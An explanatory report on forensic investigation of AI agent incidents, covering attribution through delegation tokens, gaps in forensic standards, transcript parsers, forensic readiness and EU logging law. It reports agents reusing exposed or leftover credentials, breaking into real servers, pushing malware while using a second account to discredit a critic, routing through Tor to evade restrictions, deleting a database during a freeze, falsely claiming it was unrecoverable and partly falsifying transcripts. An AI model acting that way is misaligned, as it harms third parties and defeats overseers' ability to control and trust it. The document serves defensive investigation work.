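AISI similarly could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. A legal analysis published by Mondaq argues that the agent's beliefs may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but would not by themselves satisfy any legal standard of intent. An agent's recorded reasoning may help establish what it believed. If AISI's agent had written, before sending the message, that the maintainer was a real person, the theory that it thought everything was simulated would be much weaker.

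The law may come to depend less on this question. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare agent broke no current law. It also reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested that conclusion. The government is considering making it an offence to fail to prevent such conduct. Investigators of that offence would presumably look mainly at the company's precautions, and ordinary business records are good evidence of those.

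### Which agent, and for whom?

An investigator has to know who acted before examining anyone's authority. Companies often run agents through a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Others let an agent use a user's token, the digital credential a service issues at login. Infosecurity Magazine warns that both arrangements make attribution difficult. Several agents and scheduled jobs can appear under one name in a shared account, while the actions of an agent using a borrowed token appear under the user's name.

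*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an IETF standard for passing limited access between programs, offers a way to keep the names apart. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the program from the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both. Suppose an employee called Ana uses a reporting agent, which hands part of the job to a subagent. The relevant part of the subagent's token could look like this:

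```
"sub": "ana",
"act": { "sub": "cleanup-subagent",
         "act": { "sub": "reporting-agent-7" } }
```

The `sub` field at the top names the user. The outer `act` field names the program now acting for her, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. The same deletion would leave different evidence under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Name available to the service | What remains unknown |
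|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | `reporting-service` | Which program acted, and for whom |
| Borrowed user token | `ana` | Whether Ana or her agent acted |
| Delegation token | `ana`, with the subagent and its parent | Whether Ana wanted this deletion |

The token helps an examiner only if the service copies all the names into its log. Each agent also needs its own identity, because twenty agents called `reporting-agent-7` would recreate the problem of the shared account. The token shows that Ana's access passed to the agent, but it doesn't record what she asked for. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that software outside the model record each authorisation decision, with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. That record and Ana's request could together show whether the agent had authority to delete the archive.

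Delegation records are much less useful when an agent finds a credential that nobody delegated to it. On 13 May, one of OpenAI's agents used a Hugging Face user's token, already exposed on the internet, to search for a missing file. An examiner who relied on the token alone would have suspected that user. In AISI's exercise, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. On 19 July, OpenAI agents running on another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Because one agent obtained the access and a different agent later used it, the examiner has to attribute each use separately.

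An account may not lead to a real person. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer in the AISI case that the proposed code contained malware. The agent then used a second account to discredit him. Readers of the discussion could have thought that two people supported the code, when one agent had written both sets of comments.

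### What insider investigations can contribute

When companies investigate an employee for misusing legitimate access, they compare what the employee did with what the job allowed and how the employee normally behaved. Both comparisons are useful for agents, and an investigator can also compare an agent with others that had the same model and instructions.

An agent's normal behaviour can include misconduct. OpenAI's agents had been writing files to Artifactory since 20 April at the latest, so a monitoring baseline built from their activity in June might have treated the message board as routine. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in ten runs, one with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those nine were about a fifth of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, but comparing a serious violation with other runs could still make it look fairly ordinary.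 It is therefore safer to judge an agent's actions against its written task than against average behaviour.

Investigators of insider cases also look for a motive, such as debt or a grievance. For an agent, pressure to break the rules can come from its task. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If each task is counted once, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

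This is strong evidence of an association, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board, and hard tasks may have kept them working longer. In some runs at AISI, faulty instructions led agents to believe the task had no solution within the rules, but in others, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed. An examiner should therefore check whether the task was possible, much as a fraud investigator checks a suspect's finances, and treat the result as a lead.

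Interviewing works poorly on agents, because an agent's later account of its actions is newly generated text, not a record of them. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it. Investigators will usually learn more by interviewing the people who set the task, issued the credentials and decided what the agent was allowed to do.

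In one respect, agents are easier to investigate than employees, because their operator may have a record of everything they did. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing past runs, and then looked for similar incidents on a scale few other companies could afford. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was searching around 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations.

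### When an agent incident is an ordinary intrusion

Some investigators may reasonably object that most of this is unnecessary, because several of the best-known agent incidents were ordinary break-ins. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were outsiders with stolen credentials. The company removed them and reconstructed much of their activity before it knew whose they were. Matching identifiers then connected its investigation with OpenAI's. Inside OpenAI, responders on 5 July found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and changed settings, all standard indicators of compromise.

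AISI's case supports the objection too. General security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project. If an ordinary connection had been enough, the agent might never have triggered this alert.

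The Medicare portal is a harder case for the objection because the agent broke into a server, which is what conventional methods are designed for, and Services Australia's monitoring still failed to detect the intrusion. The agency's security team was able to confirm the vulnerability, with help from its penetration testers, once it began work on an email from OpenAI. It did so on 15 September, five days after the email arrived, but the email came 83 days after the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without the email.

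A single incident can require both kinds of investigation. On 13 May, one OpenAI agent tried a stranger's token on Hugging Face while others were leaving notes on Artifactory with credentials that OpenAI had issued. Conventional methods work well for the token, because an examiner can trace where it came from and which requests used it. To investigate the notes, the examiner has to read the agents' instructions and find out whether anyone had told them what the package server was for.

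## Where existing forensic standards fall short

An examiner who collects an agent's instructions as evidence may have to explain to a court why they matter and how the examiner handled them. Examiners usually support such choices by citing a published standard. Most of these standards predate today's AI agents, but their rules are broader than their examples suggest.

### The standards an examiner would cite

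Four of the existing forensic standards come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers the first steps, from finding potential evidence to preserving it. ISO/IEC 27041 (2015), *Guidance on assuring suitability and adequacy of incident investigative method*, explains how to show that a method is fit for its purpose. ISO/IEC 27042 (2015), *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence*, covers what examiners do with evidence once they have it. ISO/IEC 27043 (2015), *Incident investigation principles and processes*, outlines the whole investigation, from preparation to closure.

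In the United States, an examiner would also cite NIST SP 800-86, the 2006 guide by Kent and colleagues. NIST SP 800-61 revision 3, from April 2025, treats incident response as part of managing cybersecurity risk. It recommends preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data but does not give detailed instructions for examining it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of forensic practitioners formed in 1998, publishes shorter guidance on particular tasks, such as copying a disk or testing a tool.

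ISO reviews its standards periodically and then confirms, revises or withdraws them. It began reviewing ISO/IEC 27041 and ISO/IEC 27042 on 15 April 2026. The review of ISO/IEC 27043 began in July 2025 and has since closed. The consultancy IsecT, in its commentary *ISO/IEC 27043*, expects ISO to confirm it unchanged. The latest review of ISO/IEC 27037 closed in December 2023, but ISO has not replaced the 2012 edition. The British version, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016*, is still listed as under review. For now, an examiner would cite the first edition of all four standards.

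### Five assumptions

| Assumption | Where it appears | Agent case that strains it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is on a device that someone can seize | ISO/IEC 27037 defines collection as gathering physical items | A cloud service deletes the agent's sandbox, and the other records are with the model provider | Supplement on exports and provider records |
| The examined software behaves the same way twice | Test data for ISO/IEC 27041, if the tester performs each action only once | OpenClaw stores the same reminder in either of two places | Interpretation |
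| Examiners can validate tools against known data | ISO/IEC 27041 | A transcript format changes between releases without documentation | Supplement with reference transcripts |
| Whoever has custody of the records controls them | The chain of custody in ISO/IEC 27037 | METR held transcripts that OpenAI had selected and agents had partly falsified | New rule on retention and access |
| The actor is a person or deterministic code | NIST SP 800-86, where analysis connects people, places, items and events | Replit's agent deleted a database despite a freeze | Supplement on evidence of authority |

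The first assumption is weaker than it looks. ISO/IEC 27037 lists devices such as floppy disks, personal digital assistants and CCTV cameras, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. IsecT's commentary *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026) places cloud computing outside the standard's scope. However, the standard separates collection from acquisition, which it defines as copying "data within a defined set", and exporting one session from a cloud service fits that definition. A supplement could specify what to record about the query and the data it left out.

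The second assumption still holds if read carefully, because repeatability applies to the examiner's process, not the agent's decisions. But the tester has to perform each action several times. If OpenClaw edits its file of periodic tasks in 30% of reminder requests, a single test has a 70% chance of missing that behavior. Ten independent tests reduce the chance to about 3%.

Custody is the hardest shortfall to fix. A standard for examiners can specify how METR should preserve 1,300 transcripts, but it can't force a provider to keep the rest or hand them over. ISO/IEC 27037 leaves such legal requirements to each jurisdiction. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation fills part of this gap, but only for criminal cases.

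ISO/IEC 27043 covers unauthorised access, data corruption, system crashes and "any other digital investigation", so agent incidents are within its scope. But an examiner who follows the usual steps could correctly link a deletion to an agent's account and stop there. A supplement to the standard could require examiners to look for the instruction, permissions and approvals behind each important action.

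### Testing a transcript parser

Examiners usually use a parser to turn a long transcript into a table of messages, tool calls and results, and few read the transcript line by line. If the parser drops a call, the call will also be missing from the timeline. ISO/IEC 27041 warns that evidence from an unassured method can be "considered inherently flawed".

The standard distinguishes verification, an optional check that a tool meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the examiner's process for using the tool works for its intended purpose. A parser may meet its specification by extracting every call from the main transcript and still be unfit for a case in which a subagent did the damage.

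To validate a parser for OpenClaw, an examiner first writes down the requirements. For example, the parser must extract every tool call with its arguments, time and result, and must report any line it can't read. The requirements should also set limits, such as the largest file the parser has to handle. The examiner then prepares a validation set, a series of tests with known inputs and expected outputs, and checks the parser's output against it. This is called black box testing because the examiner does not need to inspect the parser's code.

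It is harder to know what a parser should find in an agent's records than in an ordinary program's. A tester who sends three emails from an ordinary email program can expect three log entries, but an agent asked to send three emails may combine two of them or search the address book first. Gruber and Hilgert could compare the recovered files with the messages and events they had entered, but they had not entered the agent's reasoning or chosen its tool calls. One solution is to replace the model with a small program that returns prepared replies, so that the real harness writes a transcript whose contents the tester already knows.

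The overall score can be misleading. Suppose the parser finds 195 of the 200 calls in the validation set, or 97.5%. The set includes five replies with two calls each, and the parser missed the second call in all five. It will probably make the same error in the real case, and if the agent there always made two calls at once, the timeline would omit half of them.

A good validation set therefore includes awkward records on purpose:

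- a last line cut short when someone killed the agent
- a call with no result
- a deleted session
- a compaction
- a message in which the user has typed a false sender header

The false header matters because OpenClaw stores a Telegram sender's name and account number inside the text of the message. A carelessly written parser could attribute the message to whatever name the user typed in the false header.

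Passing all these tests does not establish an error rate for real cases, because the tester chose the records for their difficulty rather than at random. The result also applies only to the tool as tested. Under ISO/IEC 27041, anyone who customises a tool, even with a script that automates common functions, counts as a producer of it. An examiner who adds a short OpenClaw script to a commercial forensic program therefore can't rely on the vendor's test report for the script's output.

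### When the transcript format changes

A parser can pass every test in March and fail in April because the agent's developers have changed the format. An examiner would notice a crash, but other failures are less obvious. For example, if an update renames the field for failed calls from `isError` to `failed`, the old parser finds no `isError` field and lists a failed deletion as successful. A quick check would not reveal the mistake because the number of calls is still correct.

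OpenClaw's transcripts begin with a format version, which was 3 when Gruber and Hilgert examined them. A parser can reject any version it doesn't support, but this works only if the developers change the number whenever they change the format. After OpenClaw's switch from text files to a database, a parser for the old files might find nothing.

The runtime log's format can vary even within one release. Gruber and Hilgert found that the log's lists of available tools may follow the model provider's format. A parser tested on an agent that uses Gemini may therefore fail on one that uses Claude.

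Testing every combination of release, model provider and messaging service quickly becomes impractical. Ten releases, three providers and four services make 120 combinations. ISO/IEC 27041 recommends dividing a process into "atomic" parts that each do one job, so that examiners can validate and reuse them separately. If one part depends only on the release, another only on the provider and a third only on the messaging service, 17 tests are enough (10 + 3 + 4). An update that makes two of these parts depend on each other would require more tests.

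If nobody has tested the version in a case, the examiner can often test it later. OpenClaw is open source, so the examiner can install the version found on the disk and use it to create a new validation set. An old version of a proprietary agent may no longer be available, and a provider that runs the harness on its own servers may never have released it. The examiner can still search the raw transcript for call identifiers, compare the count with the parser's total, and read the disputed entries by hand.

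The standard allows an examiner to use a poor tool when no other produces a usable result, as long as the examiner documents the risks. This is sensible for a new kind of evidence, but it gives the opposing side an obvious line of questioning.

Shared test data would reduce the work of validation. Gruber and Hilgert have published their experimental data, an extraction tool, and a machine-readable description of where OpenClaw stores its records. Other examiners could build a common validation set from this material, but someone would have to update it for each new format.

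### Proposals for agent investigations

Some proposals for filling these gaps, such as Emirdag's scheme for registering agents' actions, are only drafts. NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 and asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. Better identification would help an examiner establish which agent acted, but the examiner would still need guidance on how to handle the evidence.

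Two industry texts are finished, though neither is binding. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published an incident-response guide for generative AI in 2025, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a framework the same year. Both are mainly for incident responders, so an examiner could cite them for good practice but would still need a forensic standard to defend the handling of evidence.

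An incident-response guide in SC Media is more specific about agents. It lists six kinds of evidence to collect:

- the prompt and context
- the tools and capabilities available
- the actions, with a trace of the decisions behind them
- the record of authority and delegation
- the outputs and their effects on other systems
- the configuration at the time

The guide warns against requiring the model's internal reasoning, because most products do not expose it. Instead, it recommends a "decision trace" of what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back, all of which harnesses can record. But the guide later calls for logs of "why it made each decision", which the decision trace can't fully provide.

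Academic proposals go further into causes. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into system-related, contextual and cognitive factors. In the supplier's invoice case, the hostile sentence would be a contextual factor, and mistaking a request to check the invoice for a request to pay it would be a cognitive one. Anything in the model's training that made the agent more likely to follow the sentence or misread the request would be system-related. Ezell and colleagues also point out that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out the agent's reasoning and browser history. An examiner would often need these records to tell the factors apart.

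Gruber and Hilgert's five classes of trace are a checklist for finding evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also offer a way to organise an investigation, as does the life-cycle model *FALC*. These are all research proposals that no standards body has adopted.

### Guidance or a separate framework?

One argument for keeping the existing standards is that they anticipate new kinds of evidence. ISO/IEC 27037 does not prescribe particular tools, and ISO/IEC 27042 expects investigators to devise new methods when necessary and show that they are fit for purpose. ISO/IEC 27042 also has a section on the live analysis of systems that cannot be copied, which describes a hosted model fairly well.

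A detailed agent framework could also become outdated faster than the general rules. One written in early 2025 might have required examiners to collect the model's full reasoning, but during that year, according to Gruber and Hilgert, providers moved towards encrypting the reasoning and releasing only summaries. IsecT already finds it puzzling, in its commentary *ISO/IEC 27041*, that ISO has several separate forensic standards for parts of one process. Another standard would add to the confusion. SC Media's guide similarly warns that a separate monitoring system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches".

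The case for a separate framework is that general principles don't tell examiners what to look for. Gruber and Hilgert's best example is the AutoGen study, in which Walker and colleagues did not look for reasoning or structured records of actions. A checklist of agent traces would have prompted them to look. Without a working log they might have found little, but they could at least have reported that those records were missing.

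This is a good argument for a checklist, which ISO could publish as a supplement without changing any of its principles. Examiners would still work under standards that courts know, and ISO could update the checklist as often as the software changes. The checklist would also fit in SWGDE's short documents.

Whether records exist depends on the companies that develop and run agents, so a checklist or new forensic framework for examiners would not solve the problem of missing records. Ezell and colleagues therefore also recommend what those companies should retain and make available to investigators on request. Unless a law or contract adopts those recommendations, a company can ignore them and leave the examiner without a transcript to parse.

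## Forensic readiness for organisations that deploy agents

Forensic readiness means preparing before an incident so that usable evidence is available at an acceptable cost. *Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) gives it two objectives: making incident data as useful as possible and keeping the cost of forensics low. Tan had seen how long forensics can take when he judged a contest in which 13 participants examined disk images of a compromised machine. The intruders had spent about two hours on the machine, but the examinations took about 40 hours on average, not counting the time to copy the disks or restore the system. Tan estimated that a single lead, such as the time of an alarm, could halve an 80-hour search.

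Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) turned these objectives into tasks for a whole organisation. Each has a counterpart for agents:

| Rowlingson's step | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the scenarios that need evidence | List what each agent could damage by paying, deleting or sending something |
| 2. Identify the sources of evidence | Make an inventory of agents and their records |
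| 3. Decide what to collect | Set a minimum record for every step |
| 4. Be able to collect it lawfully | Test pausing, snapshots and exports; agree terms with providers |
| 5. Set a policy for storage and handling | Store records beyond the agent's reach; prepare to suspend deletion |
| 6. Target monitoring at major incidents | Raise an alert when an action conflicts with the agent's task |
| 7. Specify when to start a formal investigation | Start one, for example, after any unauthorised contact with an outside system |
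| 8. Train staff | Teach them not to question or restart the agent |
| 9. Document the case | Practise by writing up an old run |
| 10. Involve lawyers | Have them check retention periods and reporting duties |

Monitoring detects an incident, and an incident response plan specifies who stops it and how. A company can have both and still be unable to explain what happened. For example, if a monitoring tool flags an agent's email to a stranger within a minute and an engineer shuts down the agent as the plan requires, the shutdown may also delete the sandbox that holds the only transcript.

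### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Anthropic had the opposite problem, because it kept good records but nobody had examined them closely enough. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its hacking tests for runs in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

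The retained transcripts revealed earlier incidents that possibly nothing else would have revealed. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had detected the activity. The archive also had to be large and unsampled, because only about one run in 23,500 was part of an incident. If Anthropic had kept a random tenth of its transcripts, it would have had a 53% chance (0.9^6) of keeping none of the six incident runs.

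In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that its first search, which used agents to search the transcripts, had missed an incident because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it then broadened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. Nobody can read that many transcripts, so the result makes a fifth incident less likely but does not rule one out.

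### An inventory with owners

Anthropic overlooked those runs because it had no reliable list of which ones could reach the internet. A company's inventory should list each agent's task, model, provider, credentials and network access, where its records are kept and for how long, and how to stop it. The company should test the network access, since in Anthropic's case the written description was wrong.

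Each entry also needs a named owner who can explain what the agent was supposed to do. A team name is less useful, because teams reorganise and an investigator may arrive a year later. Each agent should have its own identity so that the company can compare the inventory with its list of active credentials every month. A credential that matches no entry may belong to an agent that nobody is looking after.

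### The minimum record for each step

Tan warned that "what is not logged is lost", but he also advised companies to let a system's function determine how much it logs. An agent that drafts replies for a person to send may need less than one that sends them itself. For an agent that can do damage, the minimum would look like this in the client list case:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
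|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | The full context, or everything needed to rebuild it | Whether the stranger's address was in the context |
| Model version | Dated model name and settings | Which model to test |
| Tools offered | `read_file`, `send_email`, `ask_user` | Whether the agent could have asked first |
| Call | `send_email`, with the recipient, attachment and call identifier | What the model requested |
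| Result | The mail server's reply and message number | Whether the email went out |
| Approval | Ana, 08:59:50 UTC, with the text on her screen | Who authorised the email, and what they knew |

The harness should save the exact text Ana was shown when she approved the email, and it should also record when no approval was required. If her screen asked only "Send email?", her click is weak evidence that she accepted the recipient. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, writes that the real evidence of human oversight is a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a trigger for doing so, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, rather than the organisational chart that companies offer as proof.

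### Storage and clocks

Tan recommended sending logs to a central server because an intruder can alter the logs on a compromised machine. He also advised letting only the logging process write to the logs and restricting who can read them. An agent's shell therefore must not run under the account that writes the log, and its credentials must not give access to the central store. Tamper-evident logging can then expose changes made by anyone who still gains access.

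All the machines should take their time from the same source and record it in UTC. Tan cautioned that clocks synchronised with each other can still be wrong, so at least one needs an accurate outside reference, such as a GPS receiver. The UK Ministry of Justice's guide to forensic readiness extends the common time source to CCTV and door access systems, which can matter in an agent case. For example, if the door system shows that Ana left the building at 08:50 and an email was approved at her desk at 09:00, someone else may have approved it.

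### Pausing the agent and suspending deletion

A written instruction to pause an agent is of little use until somebody has tested it. The test should use a copy of the real setup, including subagents, and measure the time from the alert to a readable snapshot. Responders should also check which files the harness deletes when the machine resumes.

Suspending deletion is harder, since an agent's records may be subject to five or six deletion rules. The company needs a list of these rules and one procedure that suspends them all. The procedure has to take effect before the shortest retention period ends. If a harness deletes subagent records after 60 minutes, a legal hold that has to wait until Monday morning for a manager's signature will come too late. One solution is to let the on-call engineer suspend deletion immediately for seven days, and have a lawyer confirm or lift the hold within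 that time.

Contracts have to cover the records that other companies hold. A useful contract with a model provider would require it to:

- preserve specified records within a few hours of a request, including at weekends
- identify the exact model version and serving configuration
- supply the records with a description of how it selected them
- give notice before it retires a model involved in an open investigation

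A small customer may not get these terms from a large provider. If so, it should keep more of its own records. Contracts with suppliers of test environments and tools also need to specify who checks network access and who keeps the network logs. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### Rehearsals

In a rehearsal, somebody picks a random run from five weeks ago and gives the responders two hours to establish who requested it, what the agent read and did, and who approved it. The run is five weeks old so that the responders will notice if any records they need are deleted after 30 days. They then write down every question they could not answer and the setting or contract that caused the gap.

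This also measures a company's readiness better than a questionnaire does. A manager can truthfully answer that the company logs its agents even if the logs omit every recipient. Surveys by firms that sell logging software deserve particular caution, because these firms benefit from alarming results and may have questioned mainly their own customers and prospects.

### What it costs to keep every context

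Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day, with 60 model calls per run and an average context of 200 kB. Saving every context whole takes

1,000 × 60 × 200 kB = 12 GB a day

Most of this is repetition, because each call resends the earlier conversation. If each call adds 8 kB of new text, saving only the additions takes

1,000 × 60 × 8 kB = 0.48 GB a day

Over six months, the totals are about 2.2 TB and 88 GB. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $44 and $1.80 a month. Even $44 is probably less than an hour of an examiner's time costs. But an agent that takes a 500 kB screenshot at every step adds 30 GB a day, and saving only what is new doesn't help if every screenshot is different.

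The cheaper method saves the ingredients of each context, and the examiner has to put them back together. An exact reconstruction requires:

- the complete starting context, including the standing instructions and tool definitions
- every addition, in order, with its role
- every removal, including the input and output of each compaction and any results the provider's server cleared
- the exact version of the harness that assembled the text

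Removals from the context are easy to forget, but the figures above imply that some occurred. If every call added 8 kB and nothing was removed, the context would reach 480 kB by the last call and average at least 244 kB, rather than 200 kB.

The harness should also save a digest of each complete context, so that the examiner can check that a reconstructed context is identical to the original. At 32 bytes each, 60,000 digests a day take up less than 2 MB. A mismatch shows that the reconstruction is wrong but not where. The company can limit this risk by also saving the whole context whenever the model issues a call to pay, delete or send something. With one such call per run, this adds 0.2 GB a day. Neither method captures changes the provider makes later.

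### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but one that pays a company's invoices usually would not. The Act divides duties between the provider, which is the company that develops the AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. The provider may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

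In July 2026, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed most of these duties. The dates below come from the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
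| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26(6) | Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, among others. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its original date, but its reporting duty may have little effect before December 2027 because it depends on those rules. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 and had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum summarised the new dates.

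Under Article 73, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer who rewords an agent's instructions before then to fix the fault, without saving a copy of the originals, could therefore break the law.

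These duties fall well short of the minimum record above. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not list fields for agent logs. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the company's control, which may exclude those of the model provider. Six months can also be too short. If logs of Anthropic's January incident had been kept for only six months, they could have been deleted by the end of July, before Anthropic found the incident in August.

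The Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, so older systems may be exempt from these duties. Agents change often, but it is unclear whether replacing the model would always count as a significant design change.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance, much like a legal hold. This power covers most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. A large company that ignores such an order can be fined. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* puts fines in this category at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

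### Data protection

An agent's context can contain a customer's medical letter, an employee's complaint, or emails from people who don't know that the agent exists. *Digital & Multimedia Sciences* (2020), a collection of abstracts from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, includes a model of forensic readiness that counts the loss of innocent people's privacy among the drawbacks of readiness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a specific purpose for keeping personal data and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary for that purpose. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't justify keeping every prompt indefinitely in case one proves useful.

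The AI Act does not override these limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law. A company therefore has to justify what it keeps and for how long, which is easier if it sets different periods for different parts of the record. It might keep times, identifiers, tool names, model versions and the addresses of outside systems for two years, the full record of payments and deletions for one year, and all other text for 90 days.

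This compromise would lose some evidence. After seven months, a log of outside addresses might still show that an agent had reached a third party's server, but the text that could explain why would be gone. The company would, however, know from the log that an incident had happened and whom to warn.

Write-once storage can also prevent a deletion that the GDPR requires. One approach is to encrypt each run's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The stored digests still verify, but nobody can read the text. The company must keep the keys as securely as the records. It should also ask its data protection authority or lawyers whether destroying a key counts as erasure.

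### Do more records mean more exposure in court?

Tan warned that a company's logs could be used against it, and suggested that the right retention period might be anything from "no time at all" to seven years. For example, a transcript may show that the agent asked for permission twice before it deleted the data, or that earlier runs had gone wrong in the same way and nobody acted. Even a company that did nothing wrong has to pay lawyers to review the logs it kept.

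Tan also suggested that evidence acquired on a lawyer's instructions could avoid disclosure, though he said he was not a lawyer. This may protect an analysis that a company commissions because it expects a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to protect the logs, which the harness writes for ordinary business reasons.

Keeping fewer records of an agent's actions protects a company less than it seems, because other parties hold much of the damaging evidence. In the client list case, the recipient has the email and the mail provider has the delivery log. If the company has deleted the transcript, the client can still prove the leak, but the company can't show that a hostile document misled the agent or that an employee requested the email against the rules.

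Deletion is also safe only while the company has no duty to preserve. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, the records cannot be replaced, and the loss harms the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. A company is in a much better position if it deletes on a published schedule, and can prove that it suspended the schedule on the day the client complained, than if its engineers decide case by case what to delete.
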